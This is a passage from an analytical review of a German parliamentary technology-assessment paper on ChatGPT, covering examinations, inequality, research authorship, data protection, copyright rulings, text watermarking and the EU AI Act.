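Albrecht did not estimate how much work these measures would take. An extra twenty minutes with each of 200 students would add almost 67 hours of examining to the time spent reading essays. Documentation takes less time, but a student can have a chatbot write that as well. If AI use is permitted, the examiner has to decide what the student must still contribute. Doris Weßels, a German specialist in AI and academic writing, proposed a new declaration for student papers, in which students state that they worked independently throughout and steered any AI writing tools they used. Frisch, Hagenström and Reeg (2023) report the proposal in *Textgenerierende KI und gute wissenschaftliche Praxis* and add that participants in an expert workshop agreed with Weßels that users steer the AI as a tool. The declaration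 is a sensible description of good practice, but an examiner cannot check it from the finished text.

Albrecht also argued, more reassuringly, that because ChatGPT made factual mistakes, students who delegated their work to it would risk a bad mark and would need some competence to notice the errors. This argument has held up less well than anything else in the chapter. The bachelor's thesis failed in 2023, but the models have improved greatly since, and each improvement makes delegation a better strategy for students.

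Institutions' immediate task was to revise their examination rules so that students and examiners knew which aids were allowed. In October 2024, Germany's education ministers adopted recommendations on AI in schools. They called for a constructive and critical approach and made a change in examination culture one of their five topics, a position close to Albrecht's. He also saw uses for chatbots in student advice and other administration, but cited a cautionary case from the United States, where a college had to apologise for using ChatGPT to write a message of condolence to its students after a shooting at another university.

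### Who benefits most

Albrecht reported arguments that chatbots could either increase or reduce inequality among pupils. Strong pupils have often gained more from new digital tools than weak ones, and would probably also be better at instructing a chatbot and judging its answers. Work also demands more of people as such tools spread, which adds to the disadvantage of weaker pupils. Costs could widen the gap further if the better systems were available only to those who paid. On the other hand, pupils whose parents cannot help with homework can get help from a chatbot at any time. Albrecht concluded that early observations from schools pointed towards more inequality, though they came from the press and individual practitioners.

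ÖAW-ITA's *KI-Tutoren* (2025), another briefing for the Austrian parliament, is more optimistic. It describes systems that analyse a learner's progress, adapt the material and give immediate feedback. According to the briefing, they could especially help pupils from poorer or less educated families, but their effect depends on sound teaching concepts, working infrastructure and data protection. These conditions vary across Germany. Bitkom found a divide between schools in equipment and in the digital skills of their staff, and four in five teachers considered political support for digital education inadequate.

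The two arguments may both be right, because they concern different products. The hopeful one depends on pupils using something like the tutor version in the Turkish experiment. Without support from school, a pupil is more likely to end up with a general chatbot that gives the answer immediately, which was the version that lowered examination results. If well-equipped schools provide AI tutors and the others leave pupils to themselves, the technology will widen the gap even though everyone has access to AI. Albrecht passed on demands for access regardless of income, and the education ministers also included equal opportunities among their topics, but access alone would not solve this problem.

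### The longer study that parliament is still waiting for

TAB intended to examine these questions more thoroughly in its main project. TAB's *Application potentials and challenges of artificial intelligence in education* describes the plan: an expert report on international research, another on the systems used in Germany, interviews with specialists, and a roadmap of expected developments. The project concentrates on vocational training, on which Albrecht had found little. TAB planned to submit the final report for approval in the third quarter of 2025, but its activity report published in May 2026 still listed the study as unfinished and due for completion that year (TAB 2026).

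For at least three years, members of parliament had the quick paper but not the thorough one. They did have TAB's *Infrastruktursystem Bildung und Forschung* (2025), which looked for systemic risks to education and research and treats them as critical infrastructure. The Bundestag's own research service also compiled two overviews, *Zum aktuellen Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz in Bildungseinrichtungen* (2025) and *Zum Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz im Bildungsbereich* (2026), the second of which covers current studies. The delay illustrates a difficulty with the subject as much as with TAB, which wanted to wait until there were enough applications and research results to analyse. The systems under study may be obsolete by then.

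### Can a chatbot be an author?

By early 2023 at least three journal articles had named ChatGPT as an author. In another case the human authors at first concealed ChatGPT's contribution from the reviewers. The journals *Nature* and *Science* then ruled out AI authorship, because only people can take responsibility for published results. Albrecht agreed that researchers could use such systems if they disclosed that use.

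Frisch and colleagues reached the same conclusion from the German Research Foundation's code of conduct, which requires an author to make a genuine and identifiable contribution, consent to the final version and share responsibility for it. A language model cannot consent or take responsibility, so it cannot be an author however much it contributes. In a survey of people working in science and technology studies, however, 25% agreed that ChatGPT and similar models should be able to appear as co-authors, and 17% were undecided.

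The rule makes a person responsible for every paper but doesn't specify what that person must have done. Frisch and colleagues expect this to vary by discipline. In the humanities, researchers often do their original thinking through writing, while in the natural sciences much of the text documents work done elsewhere, so researchers can more easily delegate it.

### More papers, and more pressure to write them

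Albrecht saw benefits for research. Language models could speed up publication, draft routine sections such as descriptions of methods, and help researchers who write poor English. They could also suggest experiments, and related models were already predicting the structure of molecules. A serious obstacle was that training loses the link between an idea and its source, which scholars need to give credit and place the idea in its school of thought.

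His main worry was a self-reinforcing process. Researchers who write faster with AI publish more papers. Reviewers, who already could not examine everything carefully, fall further behind, and it becomes harder to keep track of a field. As workload and competition rise, other researchers have little choice but to use AI too, and the number of papers grows again. Some observers hoped that this growth would at least expose the faults of a system that rewards quantity.

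The number of papers has grown as Albrecht expected, at least at arXiv, a server where researchers post papers, usually before peer review. In October 2025, its computer science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers that had not already passed peer review elsewhere. It explained that generative AI had made such papers easy to write and that they were arriving in large numbers. The rule shifts some of the checking to journals and conferences, whose reviewers Albrecht expected to fall behind.

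There is therefore some evidence for the first steps of Albrecht's loop: AI makes certain kinds of paper quicker to write, more of them are submitted, and the people who check them have begun to turn them away. There is less evidence for the last step, in which researchers feel forced to use AI to keep up with their competitors. They may simply find it useful, and the number of papers would rise in either case. In 2024 Albrecht left open whether AI would make research more equal, by helping people who write poor English, or less equal, because the best systems and the skills to use them are unevenly spread.

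## Legal and regulatory questions for parliament

Albrecht supports government regulation because language models fundamentally affect how people process knowledge and live together, and because a few private companies control their development while public research institutions lose influence. He wants rules that prevent undesirable developments without hindering innovation. He considers laws covering several countries especially suitable, such as the European Union's AI Act, which was still being negotiated.

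### A few companies, mostly American

The paper's main figure on concentration is that five companies developed the 24 best-known generative models, which produce text, images, sound, video or code. The companies are OpenAI, Google with its subsidiary DeepMind, Meta, Runway and Nvidia. The paper adds that universities working without industry developed only two models. These statements are consistent only if they come from different lists of models.

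A count of well-known models is also a poor measure of market power. Runway, a small video company, counts as much as Google. Microsoft is missing, although it invested about $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and another $10 billion in January 2023. In return, OpenAI agreed to use Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft secured a large share of any profits, up to a hundred times the total investment.

Albrecht's explanation of the concentration is more convincing than the count. Training is so expensive that it favours companies that already have money, data, computing power and experts. These companies then get more data from users' conversations with the models. He compares the risk for science with academic publishing, where researchers have come to depend on a few large publishers.

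Most of the models came from the United States, and an initiative called LEAM aimed to build European capacity. In *Thesenpapier zu ChatGPT*, a statement for the research committee, Klüwer (2023) reported that investors had put just under €30 million into Germany's Aleph Alpha, less than a three-hundredth of Microsoft's $10 billion investment. She warned that American and Chinese corporations owned nearly all the infrastructure and therefore set the rules for everyone who built applications on it.

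Open models reduce this dependence but are harder to control. Meta gave its LLaMA model to researchers on request, but unknown people soon put it on the internet, where anyone could adapt it to any purpose.

### Personal data inside a model

Data protection law applies both to the training data and to what users type in. According to Albrecht, the training texts may contain personal information that only effective filters could keep out, and filtering so much text is difficult. Albrecht adds that after training, nobody can readily check which data a model contains, or correct or delete them, yet outsiders can sometimes reconstruct passages of the training material by querying the model.

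He found OpenAI's terms detailed but vague about what the company might do with users' entries. OpenAI reserved the right to use them to improve its systems unless users objected or connected through the programming interface. Some companies therefore banned ChatGPT at work. Schools avoided the problem by using a teacher's account, invented user details or intermediaries that passed no personal data to OpenAI. No authority had yet confirmed that these methods were lawful.

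In March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT exposed parts of users' conversations and subscribers' payment details. Italy's data protection authority had the service blocked at the end of the month, partly because OpenAI did not check users' ages adequately. ChatGPT returned about four weeks later with changes to the age check.

Members of the Bundestag asked whether Germany would do the same. In *ChatGPT und Datenschutz* (2023), the federal government replied that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applied to OpenAI and that any measures were up to the independent data protection authorities. It pointed out that people could demand to see their data and have it corrected or deleted. These rights are hard to enforce against a trained model, because information about a person may remain in the parameters even if the company stops the chatbot from printing their name.

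Authorities have since disagreed about whether language models contain personal data at all. Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in 2024 that a language model stores no personal data, so people's rights apply only to the system's inputs and outputs. The European Data Protection Board, in which the national authorities cooperate, decided in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that authorities have to examine each case. In the same month, the Italian data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million, and the company contested the fine.

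### Training on protected works

Albrecht took most of his copyright analysis from a legal opinion by Thomas Hoeren. Section 44b of the German Copyright Act, which implements EU law, allows people to copy works for automated analysis (text and data mining). According to the federal government, the work must be lawfully accessible and the rights holder must not have reserved this use. In 2023 it was unclear whether training a language model counts as text and data mining, and newspaper publishers denied that it does. The lawsuits then pending concerned image generators and program code, so Albrecht doubted that they would settle the question for text.

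In November 2025 the Munich regional court gave a partial answer when it ruled for GEMA, the German music rights society, against OpenAI. OpenAI's models had reproduced the lyrics of well-known German songs largely word for word in response to simple prompts. The court concluded that the models had memorised the lyrics and that a memorised text is a copy, even if it exists only as parameters. It found that Section 44b did not apply, because it covers copies made for analysis and not the lasting storage of a work in a model.

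The same court ruled largely for GEMA again on 31 July 2026, against the US music generator Suno. According to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report on the music site laut.de, the case concerned six songs, including "Atemlos" and "Forever Young". Suno denied copying them directly but admitted having used some protected music during development. The court barred Suno from reproducing the songs or training on them without permission and ordered it to disclose the related profits. Rath (2026), in *Klage der Gema*, reports that Suno must pay damages, whereas *KI-Urteil* says payment has not been finally decided. Neither Munich judgment was final at that point, since the OpenAI case was under appeal.

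A photographer sued LAION in Hamburg because the non-profit association had downloaded one of his pictures while compiling a training dataset. He lost in 2024 and again on appeal in December 2025. The Hamburg decisions are compatible with the one in the Munich case against OpenAI, because they were about preparing a dataset, while the Munich case was about a model that could reproduce the works. If higher courts agree with both, developers will be allowed to analyse protected works unless the owner has objected, but they will have to prevent their models from memorising them.

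That is hard to guarantee because, as Albrecht noted under data protection, nobody can readily check what a model contains. The Munich court's view of memorised lyrics is also hard to reconcile with the Hamburg commissioner's view of personal data, since a model that contains song lyrics could presumably also contain someone's address.

### Using the output and entering other people's texts

German copyright law, like the scientific journals, accepts only human beings as authors, so a language model holds no rights in its output. Albrecht describes two cases in which a person might. If the output contains a protected source largely unchanged, the original author's rights continue to apply, though users can hardly notice this because the system names no sources. If a prompt is detailed enough to settle the essential creative decisions, its writer might be able to claim rights in the result,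 but a request for "a poem about autumn" would hardly be enough.

Entering a text can also infringe copyright. OpenAI reserved the right to use prompts, so users had to respect other people's rights in the texts they entered. Examination papers are protected works, so a teacher could not lawfully give a pupil's essay to ChatGPT for marking. This matters more now that many teachers use AI for corrections. Albrecht's argument rests on the reuse of prompts, so it does not apply to accounts whose provider does not reuse them, but data protection duties still apply.

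### Labels and watermarks

In 2023 people had no general duty to label machine-written text. The provider's terms applied, as did the rules of the setting where someone used the text, such as examination regulations. Albrecht considered making such text recognisable one of the most urgent needs. A watermark is one technical way to do this. The federal government reported in *Zum Textgenerator ChatGPT des Unternehmens Open AI* (2023) that OpenAI had told the German digital minister it was working on one.

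A method by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, which Albrecht cites, shows how this can work. Before the model selects each token, a secret rule divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, depending on the token before. The system then makes green tokens slightly more likely. If half the vocabulary is green, a writer who doesn't know the rule will use about 50% green tokens, and a detector that knows it can measure the deviation:

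z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

Here T is the number of tokens and G the number of green ones. With 140 green tokens out of 200, z is about 5.7, which would happen by chance in fewer than one in ten million texts. With 14 out of 20, the same proportion, z is only 1.8, and about 6% of unmarked texts would reach that. The method therefore needs fairly long texts, as well as the developer's cooperation. Thorough rewording weakens the signal, and someone who runs an open model can switch the marking off.

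The AI Act requires providers of generative systems to mark their output in a form that machines can detect, and providers of chatbots to make clear to users that they are dealing with AI. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose this, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market more time for the technical marking.

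The editorial exception is large, because a publisher whose staff review every article and take responsibility for it need not tell readers that a machine wrote it. The duty to disclose also does not cover private letters or student essays, so examination rules still matter for the essays.

### Is a chatbot a medium?

Albrecht asks how media law should treat ChatGPT. German law regulates broadcasting closely because of its influence on public opinion, while most online services are "telemedia", which need no licence and are mainly subject to general laws. ChatGPT answers each user individually, as a private adviser would, but it reaches millions of people and collects very sensitive information from them. Albrecht asks whether general laws are enough for a service that might influence political opinions or purchases. When he wrote, ChatGPT was already recommending particular hotels and could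 place orders through plugins. Competition lawyers had apparently not yet examined such uses.

Chatbots may fall outside the category that the interstate media treaty, the agreement between the German states on media law, sets out for search engines and social networks. These intermediaries have to disclose the main criteria by which they select and rank content. The treaty defines them as services that present other people's journalism without combining it into a single offering, but a chatbot does combine it when it turns several articles into one answer. If this excludes chatbots, they have fewer duties than a search engine that only lists links, even though they have more influence over the wording.

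### From open questions to the AI Act

Albrecht called three needs particularly urgent: output recognisable as AI-generated, more transparency about data and model behaviour, and effective protection of users' data. He also asked which gaps existing law could close until the AI Act applied. In the United States, which had no specific AI law, the trade and consumer protection authority was already reminding companies that its rules against unfair practices covered AI.

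In its reply of March 2023, the federal government said that it could not assign ChatGPT to a risk class while negotiations on the EU's AI Act continued. The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, more than two years after that reply. In the meantime, authorities and courts had to rely on data protection and copyright law, which address only part of the problem.

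Developers of general-purpose models must now document them, give information to companies that build on them, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test for serious risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Training GPT-3 took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations (estimated as 6 × parameters × training tokens), about a thirtieth of the threshold.

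This only partly meets the demand for transparency, because the public gets a summary of the training content while the detailed documentation goes to authorities on request. The GDPR still governs users' data.

In education, the Act regulates specific uses rather than chatbots themselves. Systems intended to decide on admission, evaluate learning outcomes or detect cheating in examinations count as high-risk and must meet requirements such as risk management and human oversight. These requirements would apply when a school buys a system to mark essays, but not when a pupil asks ChatGPT to explain fractions. The rules were also due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them for uses such as education, until December 2027 at the latest.

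Germany missed the Act's August 2025 deadline for naming its supervisors. Hausding's *Abstimmung über die Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) announced that the Bundestag would debate the implementing law on 11 June 2026. A day later, ntv's *Bundesnetzagentur wird zentrale Aufsichtsbehörde für Künstliche Intelligenz in Deutschland* (2026) reported that the law had passed and that the Bundesnetzagentur, the regulator for telecommunications and energy networks, would be the central authority. According to Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring*, the law took effect on 29 July. The agency monitors AI systems on the market and receives complaints.

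The European Commission, not the Bundesnetzagentur, supervises general-purpose models. *KI-Aufsicht für Unternehmen*, an article on Dr. Datenschutz, a data protection consultancy's blog, argues that the data protection authorities usually matter more than the Bundesnetzagentur to companies using AI. The consultancy has an interest in saying so, but the argument is plausible because most office uses are not high-risk and many involve personal data.

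### Measures short of a law

Albrecht hoped that soft law, meaning recommendations and commitments without legal force, might work faster than the AI Act. He gave the examples of asking developers to discuss their systems with other disciplines and the public, and funding research on bias and better tests. Critics suspected that some test questions had been in the training data, so a model might have scored well only because it had seen the answers. They also objected that OpenAI had tested GPT-4 mainly internally. Albrecht suggested closer links between research and regulation to counter the competitive pressure on developers.

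Albrecht also suggested guidance for public authorities. According to the government's second reply, by June 2023 a group of digital ministry staff was testing language models in a secure environment to work out rules for possible wider use. On public participation, Albrecht mostly raised questions about how to include everyone affected, how teachers and others could share their practical experience, and how to discuss the technology publicly without encouraging its misuse.

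### The hearing of 26 April 2023

The committee publicly discussed the paper with experts five days after it appeared. Two of them, Rasmus Rothe and Tina Klüwer, represented the KI Bundesverband, Germany's AI industry association, and both were more worried about overregulation than Albrecht was.

Rothe, in *Expertengespräch ChatGPT*, warned that strict rules would drive the development of models out of Europe. He compared failing to develop and use AI on a large scale to rejecting computers or the internet. He accepted that data protection, safety and ethics needed attention in the long run, but wanted restrained regulation in the short term. However, companies were already building the models into search engines and office software, and rules become harder to introduce once many people depend on a product.

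Klüwer was more concerned with what the law should regulate than with timing. She accepted rules for risky uses, wanted possible gaps in liability law closed, and supported transparency requirements and codes of conduct for individual industries. But she firmly rejected regulating algorithms, because the risk depends on the use and the data. The same model needs strict control when it assesses an asylum application but not when it drafts a birthday greeting.

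The argument is weaker for defects that arise in training. A school or small company that uses a model cannot inspect its training data or remove what it has memorised. Only the developer can do much about such defects, and its mistakes carry over into every application of the model. The AI Act follows Klüwer for most systems, grading them by use, but adds duties for the developers of general-purpose models. In its March reply, the federal government had asked for a balance between openness to innovation and standards for trustworthy AI, which both sides could have accepted.

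### Loss of control, in two footnotes

The paper raises the possibility of people losing control of advanced AI only in footnotes, one on a safety test of GPT-4 and one on the open letter of March 2023. In the letter, the Future of Life Institute called on laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation. In the main text, Albrecht mentions only that several groups had called for more reflection, apparently with very different intentions. The footnote on the letter links to it and to two critical responses, including one from Urs Gasser of the Technical University of Munich, who argued that a pause would not help.

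The committee was mainly interested in education, and the chatbots of early 2023 could do little without a user, so there were reasons to leave out loss of control. But Albrecht accepted press reports and early warnings as sufficient grounds for including other topics. By that standard, a public appeal from well-known AI researchers deserved at least a paragraph. The EU code of practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in July 2025, lists loss of control among the four risks that signatories must always assess in their most capable models.
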